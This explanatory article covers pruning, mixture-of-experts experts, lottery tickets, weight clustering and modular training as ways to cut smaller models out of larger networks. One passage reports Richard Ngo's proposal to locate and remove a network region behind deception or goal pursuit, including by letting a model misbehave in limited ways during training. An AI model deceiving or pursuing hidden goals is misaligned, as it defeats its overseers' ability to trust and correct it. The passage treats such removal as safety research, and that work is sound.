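# Extracting smaller models from a trained neural network: pruning, modularity and spawning

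## What it means to cut a smaller model out of a larger one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the training data. Language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, have from under a billion to a few trillion weights, and training a large one is expensive. Engineers who need a smaller or more specialised model may therefore try to extract one from an existing large model, called the parent model. A sub-model is a subset of the parent's weights that runs as a model of its own. Spawning means producing one or more separate working models from the parent's weights instead of training each from scratch.

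Extraction could also help with safety, since a developer who could remove the part of a model that holds a dangerous skill could release the rest. Both uses depend on how a trained network arranges its skills. A cut between parts leaves a working model on either side if each skill sits in its own part, but if every skill draws on the whole network, any cut damages all of them.

### The parts of a network, and which of them can go

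Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe this list, called the residual stream, as a shared communication channel that each component reads from and adds its output to.

A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, for instance from a subject to the place where its verb has to agree. The MLP works on each token separately and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its incoming weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and writes the result back through its outgoing weights. Pythia-1B, a small research model, has 16 layers,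 each with eight heads and 8,192 neurons (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*), for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

A head can be deleted because its output is added to the outputs of other components. Removing it leaves one fewer term in the sum, but every later component still receives a list of numbers of the right length, so the network runs, though perhaps badly. The same holds for a neuron or a whole layer.

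Deleting a head or a neuron means deleting the weights that serve it, which *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists. For a head, these are its query, key and value weights, which determine where the head attends and what it copies, and its share of the output matrix. For a neuron, they are its incoming and outgoing weights. In Pythia-1B, a neuron has 4,096 weights and a head has about two million. Engineers can also narrow the residual stream, which removes rows or columns from nearly every matrix in the model.

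All of this is structured pruning. Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that seem to matter least to zero. It allows finer cuts, but structured pruning leaves compact matrices that ordinary chips process efficiently, as *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) explains. Several studies cited in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found deeper layers easier to prune than early ones. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) takes structured pruning as far as 95% sparsity, though that figure describes the model's size and doesn't measure how much ability it keeps.

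Many of the largest current models have one more kind of part. In a mixture of experts (MoE), many small feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of the single MLP block in most layers, and a router activates a few of them for each token. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, break the output of the experts for a token *t* down into two sums, which in simplified notation are

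$$y(t) = \sum_{e} r_e(t)\, F_e(t), \qquad F_e(t) = \sum_{i} h_{e,i}(t)\, v_{e,i}$$

The second sum gives *F*, the output of a single expert *e*. Each neuron *i* in the expert contributes its activation *h* times its outgoing weights *v*. The first sum adds the experts' outputs, each multiplied by *r*, the weight the router assigns to that expert for this token. This weight is zero for experts the router does not select. Deleting an expert removes one term from the first sum, and the router then selects from the remaining experts.

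Experts are a tempting target because they can hold most of a model's weights, while only a few run for any one token. In the model that *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) documents, each of 23 MoE layers has 128 experts of just under 10 million weights each, plus a shared expert twice that size that runs on every token. The experts together hold 29.8 billion of the model's 31.7 billion weights. Only six of the 128 run for any one token, along with the shared expert, so about 1.8 billion expert weights are active at a time. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts with 16 chosen per token, and 104 billion active weights out of 2.8 trillion. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that the idle experts must still be kept in memory because the next token may need them. A user who wants only one kind of text therefore keeps many weights in memory that seldom run.

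### Four ways to get a smaller or narrower model

Pruning starts from the parent and deletes, and the hard part is choosing what. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, use a rule that shows the general idea. They take a sample of data from the task that the small model should keep, the calibration data. Then they switch off one component *g*, an operation known as ablation, and measure how far the model's average error, its loss *L*, moves:

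$$s_g = \left| \mathbb{E}\big( L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta_g^{*}),y) \big) \right|$$

The symbol θ stands for the parent's weights, and θ* with the subscript *g* stands for the same weights after the ablation. Pruning removes the components with the lowest scores first. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time takes too long, so for large models Michaud and colleagues estimate every score at once from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A pruned model usually performs worse than its parent at first. Recovery training, a short period of further training, then restores some or most of the lost performance.

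An engineer divides a larger model by sorting its components into groups, each of which can run alone or with a shared core. The engineer keeps more than one group and may keep them all.

Distillation trains a separate, smaller network, called the student, to imitate the parent's outputs, usually the full set of probabilities that the parent gives to possible next tokens. The student doesn't need to contain any of the parent's weights. Engineers also combine distillation with pruning. They prune the parent first, then train the pruned network to imitate the original.

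The fourth way is to fine-tune a copy of the parent, which means training all of its weights further on narrower data. The result behaves like a specialist but is as big as the parent. DeepSeek combined fine-tuning with distillation to make the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields from one base model, then distilled them all into a single model. It calls the specialists experts, but each is a whole model and is unrelated to the experts inside an MoE layer.

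Fine-tuning reuses all of the parent's weights, pruning and dividing reuse some, and distillation on its own reuses none. Only pruning and dividing produce sub-models in the strict sense.

A sub-model has its own file of weights and can diverge from its parent, unlike another running copy of the full model. Agent software often launches many such copies and gives each a share of a job. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*, the company's analysis of Moonshot AI's trillion-weight model, discusses a swarm of 300 subagents. A subagent of this sort is the full model run with its own instructions, so if Moonshot corrects the weights, the correction reaches every instance that loads them.

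### Sufficient and necessary parts

A part of a network can "do" a task in two senses. It is sufficient if it performs the task alone, and necessary if the rest of the model fails without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain why neither property implies the other.

A hypothetical network has four neurons and raises one flag for French text and another for dates. Neuron 1 responds to French accents and neuron 2 to common French words. Either can raise the French flag, and every French text in the test has both features. Neuron 3 responds to the name of a month and neuron 4 to a number beside it, and the date flag goes up only when both neurons are active. If we keep only neuron 1, the French flag still works, so neuron 1 is sufficient for it. If we delete only neuron 1, the flag still works because neuron 2 can raise it,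 so neuron 1 is not necessary. Neuron 3 is necessary for the date flag but not sufficient, because the flag needs both neuron 3 and neuron 4.

Neuron 1 is enough for a small French detector, but making a model unable to recognise French requires removing both neurons 1 and 2. A rule that scores one component at a time would give each neuron a score of zero and might delete both by accident. Real transformers also have such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that become active only after another head is ablated, and cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

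Yao and colleagues turn the two ideas into scores. They give Pythia-1B pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and compute the gap *G*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "is" and "are". For the fully trained model the gap is 3.48, which makes the right verb typically some 30 times as probable as the wrong one. For a set of components *C*,

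$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow avg}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

where *b* is the original sentence and *s* its partner. Necessity is 1 if the preference vanishes once the activations of *C* give way to their averages. Sufficiency is 1 if pasting in the activations from the partner sentence changes the verb as completely as changing the subject would. In the trained model, 18 neurons and a single attention head carry most of the agreement signal.

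Those 19 components are a very small part of the network, but they could not run on their own as a grammar model. They are sufficient only in the sense that they control the outcome inside an otherwise intact network. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's activation restores the answer because that activation already reflects the head's output. But permanently removing the head leaves the neuron without "Nobel" to combine with "Peace". A sub-model must include everything upstream that the important components depend on, which is a much harder test to pass.

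### Why neurons may be the wrong place to cut

Each neuron in the French detector had a single function. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that this happens because a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "is in French") than it has neurons. The network gives each feature a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap a little.

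"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a tiny network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Fitting in more features than dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also looks like its neighbour at a strength of about 0.31. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so they cause little interference. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger networks have room for many more features.

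If the pentagon's two dimensions are two neurons, and feature 1 points along neuron 1, then deleting neuron 2 leaves feature 1 intact. Features 2 and 5 both shrink to 0.31, and features 3 and 4 both become −0.81, so the features in each pair can no longer be told apart. The deletion damages four of the five features and removes none cleanly. Elhage and colleagues say they do not know how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, also concludes that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers.

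Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that two functions can be separable even if each uses every neuron, because they can occupy separate subspaces that are not aligned with individual neurons. They test for double dissociation, a method neuroscientists use to study brain injuries, in which damage to one part impairs the first function and spares the second, and damage to another part does the opposite. In small recurrent networks with a smooth activation function, ablating sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Rotating the axes first raised the score to 0.37, and using a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. The evidence for large vision and language models is weaker, because it rests more on which inputs lie close together in each subspace.

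A pruning tool that deletes neurons cannot isolate a module that lies along directions combining several neurons. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can apply a linear map to the residual stream and undo it in the weights that follow without changing the model's behavior, so one could conceivably cut the residual stream along rotated axes. Inside an MLP block, such a map generally cannot be undone this way, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

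### Modules by design and modules by training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two kinds of modularity. In architectural modularity, the designer builds the system from several networks, each trained on its own objective. Emergent modularity develops inside a single network during training. It requires the weights to form a modular structure and the modules to correspond to particular functions, which the structure alone doesn't guarantee.

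Ngo thinks emergent modules would matter a good deal for safety. If developers could find the region behind deception or the pursuit of goals, they could set its weights to zero and retrain the rest of the network, hoping to recover useful skills without the unwanted trait. Finding such a region would be easier than reading a network's individual thoughts; neurologists can likewise locate language in the brain without knowing how it works. Ngo also speculates that developers could let a model misbehave in limited ways during training, so that the misbehaviour becomes concentrated in a module they can then remove.

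Part of the case for modularity in neural networks rests on an analogy with brains, where an injury can destroy one ability and spare others. The analogy is imperfect because brains have a physical reason to form local clusters that standard artificial layers lack. Connections between distant neurons in a brain need more material and take longer to carry signals, whereas a neuron in a standard artificial layer connects equally easily to every neuron in the next.

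MoE models fall between Ngo's two categories. A designer sets the boundaries between experts, but all the experts train together on one objective, and training determines what each one does. Zhou and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter most to a given domain, such as mathematics or medicine, in six MoE models. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same domain, compared with 15–24% between samples from different domains. Specialised neurons therefore exist, and they cluster in certain experts. Between 13% and 23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons exclusive to a domain, but those experts served other domains too. Deleting an expert because it looks unimportant for medicine may therefore remove some medical ability, and keeping the "medical" experts also keeps a good deal of ability in other domains.

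### Two expectations

Michaud and colleagues frame the underlying question as how a capable model gets its ability. It may have learned a large and varied collection of circuits, each specific to a task. Someone who finds the right circuits should then be able to move them into a small model that performs that task as well as its parent. Or the model may apply a single general algorithm to everything, in which case it may be impossible to make a narrow model as strong as the general one.

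Many researchers favor the first picture. *CircuitTree* (2026) describes the hope of taking networks apart into Lego-like pieces, and merges 39 separately discovered circuits into one that transcribes English syllables, although none of the 39 had been pruned for that task. Earlier work on "winning tickets", small subnetworks that can learn a task by themselves, suggests the same picture.

Li and Subramani found mixed evidence on whether tasks share components. When they ablated the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for one task, other tasks suffered almost as much, which suggests that the tasks share these components. The difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points of accuracy, depending on how the components were selected. When they selected individual neurons instead, the damage was far more specific to the task. But the important neurons changed from one example to the next, and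 those that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A model may well have a common core, for grammar and the like, with specialised parts around it. A sub-model would then have to include the core, and how much smaller it could be than the full model would depend on the core's size.

Both pictures describe models produced by ordinary training, which rewards good predictions but not clear boundaries between parts. A developer who wants a model that can be divided cleanly may therefore have to train for that from the start and accept any resulting loss of accuracy or extra computation.

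## Early tests on small networks: winning tickets, clusters and one module per class

### Pruning by estimated damage

In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to shrink a network that read handwritten digits, and needed to know which of its 2,578 adjustable weights it could do without. Testing every deletion would have taken too long, so they estimated the damage from the shape of the error function around the trained weights. If each weight *u* changes by a small amount δ*u*, the training error *E* changes by

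$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + O(\lVert \delta U \rVert^3)$$

Here *g* is the slope of the error with respect to a weight. The curvature *h* with a repeated index measures how sharply the error bends as one weight moves, and *h* with two different indices measures how far the effect of changing one weight depends on a change in another. Le Cun and colleagues keep only the second term. A fully trained network sits at a minimum of the error, where every slope is zero, so the first term vanishes. They drop the last term by treating the error as roughly quadratic. They also drop the terms for pairs of weights, because the full table of curvatures for a network this size has about 6.5 million entries. Deleting weight *k* means changing it by minus its own value, so its estimated damage,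 or saliency, is

$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}\,u_k^2}{2}$$

The procedure is to train the network, delete some of the weights with the lowest saliency, retrain and repeat. The digit-recognition network performed almost as well after about 1,500 weights, or 60% of the total, were deleted. Deleting the smallest weights first hurt performance more, and random deletion hurt it so much that the curve would not fit on the same chart.

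The formula predicted the damage well for roughly the first 800 deletions and then underestimated it, partly because it leaves out interactions between pairs of weights. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and the error is half the square of the change in their sum. Each has a saliency of 0.5, so the formula predicts an error of 1 for deleting both, but the actual error is 2. The French-text detector, in which either of two neurons could signal French text, is an extreme case of the same problem.

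The method in Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) includes the interactions between pairs of weights that Optimal Brain Damage ignores. They reported that Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size often remove the wrong weights, and that their own method could prune more weights for the same error. They also warned that a small weight can be necessary for low error. Researchers still rank parts by estimated damage, and the score that Michaud and colleagues use for neurons is a recent example. The cruder rule of deleting the smallest weights also remained in use, and the best-known pruning experiment of the following decades relied on it.

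### Winning tickets

By the 2010s engineers could often prune 90% of a network's weights without hurting its accuracy. Yet if they built a network with only the surviving connections and trained it from scratch, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that the missing ingredient was the set of random values from which the weights had started. Their experiment has four steps:

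1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, typically 20%, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Rewind each surviving weight to its saved starting value, and train the thinned network again.

Deleting 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that matches the full network's test accuracy, in no more training steps, when trained alone from its original starting values. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its starting values were lucky.

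They began with Lenet, a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of Lenet's weights reached its best validation score 38% sooner than the full network. They then moved to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and dogs, and to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Tickets again held up at a fraction of the full size:

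| Network | Task | Weights in full network | Share kept | Test accuracy compared with full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | MNIST | 266,000 | 13.5% | 0.3 points higher |
| Lenet | MNIST | 266,000 | 3.6% | equal |
| Conv-2 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 3.4 points higher |
| Conv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 11.1% | 3.5 points higher |
| Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 26.4% | 3.3 points higher |
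| Resnet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 271,000 | 27.1% | equal, with warm-up |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 1.5% | at least equal, with warm-up |

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's connections but gave them new random starting values. Lenet then began to lose accuracy when 21% of its weights were left, whereas the original tickets did not until 2.9% were left. At 21%, the original ticket learned two and a half times as fast as the reinitialized one and was half a percentage point more accurate. So the pattern of connections alone does not explain the tickets' performance on these networks.

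At the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, tickets from the two deeper networks in the table did no better than redrawn ones. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets in VGG-19 at that rate only with warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. In Resnet-18 they needed both warm-up and a lower rate.

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) challenged the role of the starting values more directly. In its experiments, pruned networks trained well from new random weights, and under structured pruning the winning ticket had no advantage. Frankle and Carbin confirmed part of this when they found that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values. Beyond 80%, the original values made a large difference, and with them the network could lose up to 98.5% of its weights. The structured pruning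 result matters more for extraction, which usually aims for a model that takes little compute to run.

The original method failed on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that a ticket from ResNet-50 reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. A subnetwork with randomly chosen connections reached 73.1%.

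They traced the failure to instability early in training. To measure it, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights but showed them the images in different orders, then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results. For all but the smallest network, error along that line rose to the level of random guessing, so the copies had settled on quite different solutions. The rise disappeared if they trained the network a little before copying it, for 3% of training with a small CIFAR-10 network and 20% with ResNet-50. Pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when copies of them could be trained in this way without error rising between the results.

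The remedy was to rewind the weights to an early point in training instead of to their initial values. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that ResNet-50 could lose 70% of its weights and still train to full accuracy when the remaining weights were rewound to 4.4% of the way through training. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes rewinding to an early point as the more reliable method for deep networks. The need for this remedy weakens the original claim, because it means that lucky initial weights are not enough at larger scale and the whole network has to train for a while before a winning ticket exists.

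### Why a ticket is not a module

A winning ticket for MNIST is a sparser version of the whole network that can be trained to recognise all ten digits. The experiment does not assign separate groups of weights to different digits. The ticket does not work when Frankle and Carbin first extract it, because they reset its weights to their random starting values. Once trained, it is sufficient for the task, but the experiment does not show whether some of the deleted weights could have done the job as well.

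Some later results suggest that suitable subnetworks are plentiful. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers started with an untrained Wide ResNet-50, a large image network with random weights. Only by choosing which weights to keep, they found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that a random network with twice the depth of a target network, and enough width, contains a subnetwork that approximates the target. An untrained network has no skills to divide, so the skill comes from searching for the subnetwork, which succeeds because a large network offers so many combinations of weights.

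Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found similar redundancy in trained language models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but updated only a random 1% of the weights. Twenty different random selections all did about as well as training every weight, although any two of them overlapped no more than chance would predict. Performance held up when they trained as few as roughly 0.05% of the weights and collapsed at around 0.01%. The model still used all the weights that weren't updated, so none of these selections is a sub-model. The results are evidence against the idea that training has to change one particular part of the network to teach it the new skill.

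*One Loop, Two Gains* instead treats winning tickets as evidence that the capacity to learn a task is unevenly spread among the weights. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, suggest why some starting weights might be better placed. In their toy network, a winning ticket preserves locations that are already close to where training will put the features and that interfere little with one another. This fits the view of features as overlapping directions, and it suggests that which weights survive matters less than the geometry they preserve. Neither account gives the surviving weights a function separate from that of the rest.

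### Clusters in the weights

A more direct test is to look for groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to everything else. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, each weight is an edge between two neurons, and the edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight. An algorithm then sorts the neurons into *k* clusters, looking for a division with a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

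$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster *X*. The denominator is the total strength of the edges at each neuron, summed over the neurons in the cluster. Each fraction is therefore the share of a cluster's connections that lead outside it, and dividing the n-cut by *k* gives the average share. A network with no edges between its clusters would score zero.

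Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters and small networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Part of any score comes merely from having a few large weights and many small ones, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the shuffled networks. Their results on MNIST were:

| Network | n-cut | Average share of connections leaving a cluster | n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
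|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2–10.4 | 85–87% | – | – |
| Trained | 10.02 | 84% | 10.17 | 98.0% |
| Trained, then 90% pruned | 8.88 | 74% | 9.18 | 98.4% |
| Same, with dropout | 8.35 | 70% | 9.25 | 97.9% |
| Started in clusters, trained, then 90% pruned | 5.75 | 48% | 9.20 | 98.3% |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Every trained network in the table was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled versions, so the clusters are real. But they are far from separate, since about three quarters of a typical cluster's connections still lead out of it after ordinary training and pruning. A good part of the improvement in clusterability also comes from having fewer weights, because the shuffled networks improved too.

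Filan and colleagues also asked where the clusters come from. Before pruning, training did not make networks more clusterable when they had too many randomly labelled random images to memorise, but it did when they memorised a smaller set. Clusters therefore seem to come with learning rather than with weight updates alone. In another test, the researchers trained networks to output the last figure of the sum of two digits shown side by side. A network could gain from processing each half separately, and clusters stood out more clearly against the shuffled versions than when both halves showed the same digit. The researchers also mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, expecting different regions to handle the two kinds of image and the mixed task to produce clearer clusters than either task alone. Instead, its score fell between the scores for the two separate tasks.

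After pruning, small convolutional networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Six well-known ImageNet networks were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, though sometimes narrowly. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.13, against an average of 4.19 for its shuffled versions. The first version of the work was titled *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). The 2021 paper uses the term "clusterability" instead, and describes it only as giving hope that networks are "in some sense modular". The newer term is more apt because the n-cut depends only on the weights and cannot show what any cluster does.

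### Training a network into clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, asked whether such clusters are separate enough to study one at a time. They adapted Filan and colleagues' method to cluster the neurons on either side of a single layer of weights, and scored the result by the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

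$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

A random division into two clusters scores about 0.5. The best division Golechha and colleagues found in a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6, and the score fell as the number of clusters rose. They got similar results with Pythia-70m, a small language model. They call the clusters "highly enmeshed".

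This is compatible with the earlier finding by Filan and colleagues that trained networks have more structure than shuffled ones. Golechha and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could extract a cluster, and a modest improvement on chance is of little use for that when about 40% of the squared weight runs between the two halves.

They therefore changed the training. Their loss function is the usual prediction error minus a reward for clusterability:

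$$L = L_{CE} - \lambda C$$

The coefficient λ, which they set to 40, controls how heavily training weighs modularity relative to accuracy. Any weight that crosses a cluster boundary lowers *C*, so training pushes such weights towards zero unless they improve accuracy enough to compensate. They found that looking for natural clusters first didn't help, so they cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, and training arranged the computation to fit. This suggests that the clusters in ordinary networks are enmeshed because nothing pushes them to separate, at least on tasks this simple. Filan and colleagues had seen something similar when strengthening the weights inside randomly assigned groups before training produced by far the lowest n-cut in the table above.

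Golechha and colleagues tested whether each cluster was sufficient or necessary for recognising a class by running it alone and then running the others without it. In a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters, one was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. The researchers also removed every connection that did not contribute to recognising a given class and measured the remaining circuit. These circuits had on average 61.25% more parameters in the network trained without the penalty than in the one trained with it, ranging from 33% more for aeroplanes to 90% more for dogs.

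They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in the same way. About 30% of the test samples needed all four clusters in the ordinary version, compared with about 1% in the modular one. The penalty applied only to the MLP blocks, so the clusters still shared the attention heads and the residual stream, and none of them was a language model of its own. Other researchers have since trained transformers with most of their weights at zero.

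### One module per class

Pan and Rajan approached the problem from software engineering, where programmers routinely reuse one part of a program or replace a faulty one. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (2020), they split each trained classifier into ten modules, one for each class. They used 16 small networks, with one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each, and four image datasets: handwritten digits, the letters A to J, Japanese characters and items of clothing.

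To build a module for the digit 5, their method runs up to 1,000 images of fives through the network and removes connections to neurons that stay inactive. This leaves a network that outputs "5" for every image, because the connections that recognised other digits are gone. The method then runs images of other digits, restores the connections they use most, and merges the nine other outputs into a single "not 5" output. All ten modules process each new image in parallel. If several modules or none identify the image as their digit, the method chooses the digit of the most confident module.

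The reassembled modules lost only 0.01% accuracy on average compared with the original networks, and in nine of the 16 cases they matched or beat them. But the modules shared much of their content. Pan and Rajan measured the overlap between pairs of modules with the Jaccard index, which is 0 for no shared content and 1 for identical modules, and found averages between 0.40 and 0.75. One variant of their method produced modules with almost no overlap in 14 of the 16 networks, and accuracy was below 25% in all 14. In the other two networks, the modules still overlapped by about half, and accuracy was 96% and 84%. So each module worked because it contained its own copy of much of the network. Where accuracy held up, the modules kept about two-thirds of the original network's connections on average, so a full set of ten has more than six times as many connections as the original.

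Reuse worked well within a single network. Pan and Rajan combined every pair of modules into a two-class classifier and compared each classifier with a network trained on those two classes alone. For handwritten digits, 36 of the 45 pairs did at least as well. Classifiers for similar classes could fail badly. The one for shirts and T-shirts was only 52.4% accurate, compared with 84.7% for a network trained on just those two classes.

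Combining modules from different networks reduced accuracy more. A classifier for base-12 numerals, built from all ten digit modules and the modules for A and B, was 83.40% accurate, while a network trained on the same twelve symbols reached 91.45%. Symbols that look alike were again hard to tell apart. The modules for the digit 1 and the letter I together scored 57.0%, against 96.3% for a trained network. The module for 1 came from a network trained only on digits, so it had not learned to reject an I.

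Pan and Rajan also repaired a network by replacing one of its modules. They trained the network on 6,000 examples of each digit except 5, for which they used only 500. Replacing its module for 5 with one from a better network raised overall accuracy from 96.82% to 98.66%. When the old module had no such defect, only 10 of 40 replacements helped, and accuracy fell by 0.76% on average.

Later work extended the method to larger kinds of network. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) reports that dividing a network slightly reduces its accuracy, and its modules can be combined only if they take images of the same size. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a summary from Rajan's laboratory, also covers recurrent networks for language, where an extra module can add a new language to a translation model. Other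 researchers formed the modules during training. Their method, described in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), can then reuse a few modules for a smaller task without retraining.

Networks that sort images into ten classes are an easy case for extracting modules. The network has a separate output for each class and the training images are already sorted, so the engineer knows in advance what the modules should be and which data to use to find them. A language model has outputs for tokens but none for medicine or arithmetic, and one sentence may call on both, so anyone who wants to remove a single skill has to find its boundaries first. The image classes are also mutually exclusive, so each module only has to answer a yes-or-no question. Finally, these networks are tiny and have spare capacity, so copying most of one into each of ten modules takes very few resources.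 In a model with billions of weights, that much copying would defeat the purpose of extracting a smaller one.

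## Cutting a single skill out of a dense language model

A dense language model uses all of its weights on every token. An engineer who wants to keep only its ability to program has to specify that ability with examples, usually a large sample of code, and then find which neurons the model needs to handle them. The result is hard to judge because nobody knows beforehand which neurons a perfect cut would keep. Michaud and colleagues therefore started with an artificial task whose skills they could define exactly, then moved on to handwritten digits and a language model.

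### An artificial task with known skills

They call the task compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input consists of *m* control bits *c* and *n* task bits *x*. Every control bit *t* has its own set *I* of *k* task bits, and the sets do not overlap. The network must output the parity of all the task bits whose control bit is on:

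$$y = \bigoplus_{t:\,c_t=1}\ \bigoplus_{i \in I_t} x_i$$

The symbol ⊕ means adding up the bits and keeping only whether the total is odd.

Take three control bits, A, B and C, and nine task bits. Suppose that A goes with the first three task bits, B with the next three and C with the last three, and that the task bits are 110 100 111. The right output depends on which control bits are on:

| Control bits on | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Output |
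|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 111 | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 110 100 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 110 100 111 | 6 | 0 |

Problems with one control bit on are called atomic, and those with several on are called composite. To solve a composite problem, a network that can already compute the parity of each set only has to combine the results. In the last row, for example, the three sets have parities of 0, 1 and 1. The parity of those three bits is 0, which is also the parity of all nine original bits.

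Michaud and colleagues tested how much networks depend on learning simpler tasks first. They used four control bits with four task bits each, so the composite task covered 16 of the 64 task bits, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. When the training data included the four atomic tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, although only a fifth of those examples were composite. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it.

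Parity is hard to learn directly because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than guessing, so partial progress doesn't lower its loss. The atomic tasks let the network learn in stages. Depth also helped, as expected if later layers combine what earlier ones compute. With a single hidden layer of the same width, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task, and much more slowly. The single-layer networks still did better than the networks trained on the composite task alone, so broad data must also help in a way the shortcut doesn't explain.

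If real skills build on one another like this, training a small model only on the skill it needs may fail, and extracting the skill from a general model may be the only practical route. Michaud and colleagues caution that the task is contrived and that narrow training works well in many fields. They note that a self-driving car, for example, does not need to be trained on a broad collection of text.

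### Scoring neurons and concentrating a skill

In these small networks, Michaud and colleagues could measure each neuron's ablation score directly. For language models they used the gradient estimate, which they call the attribution score:

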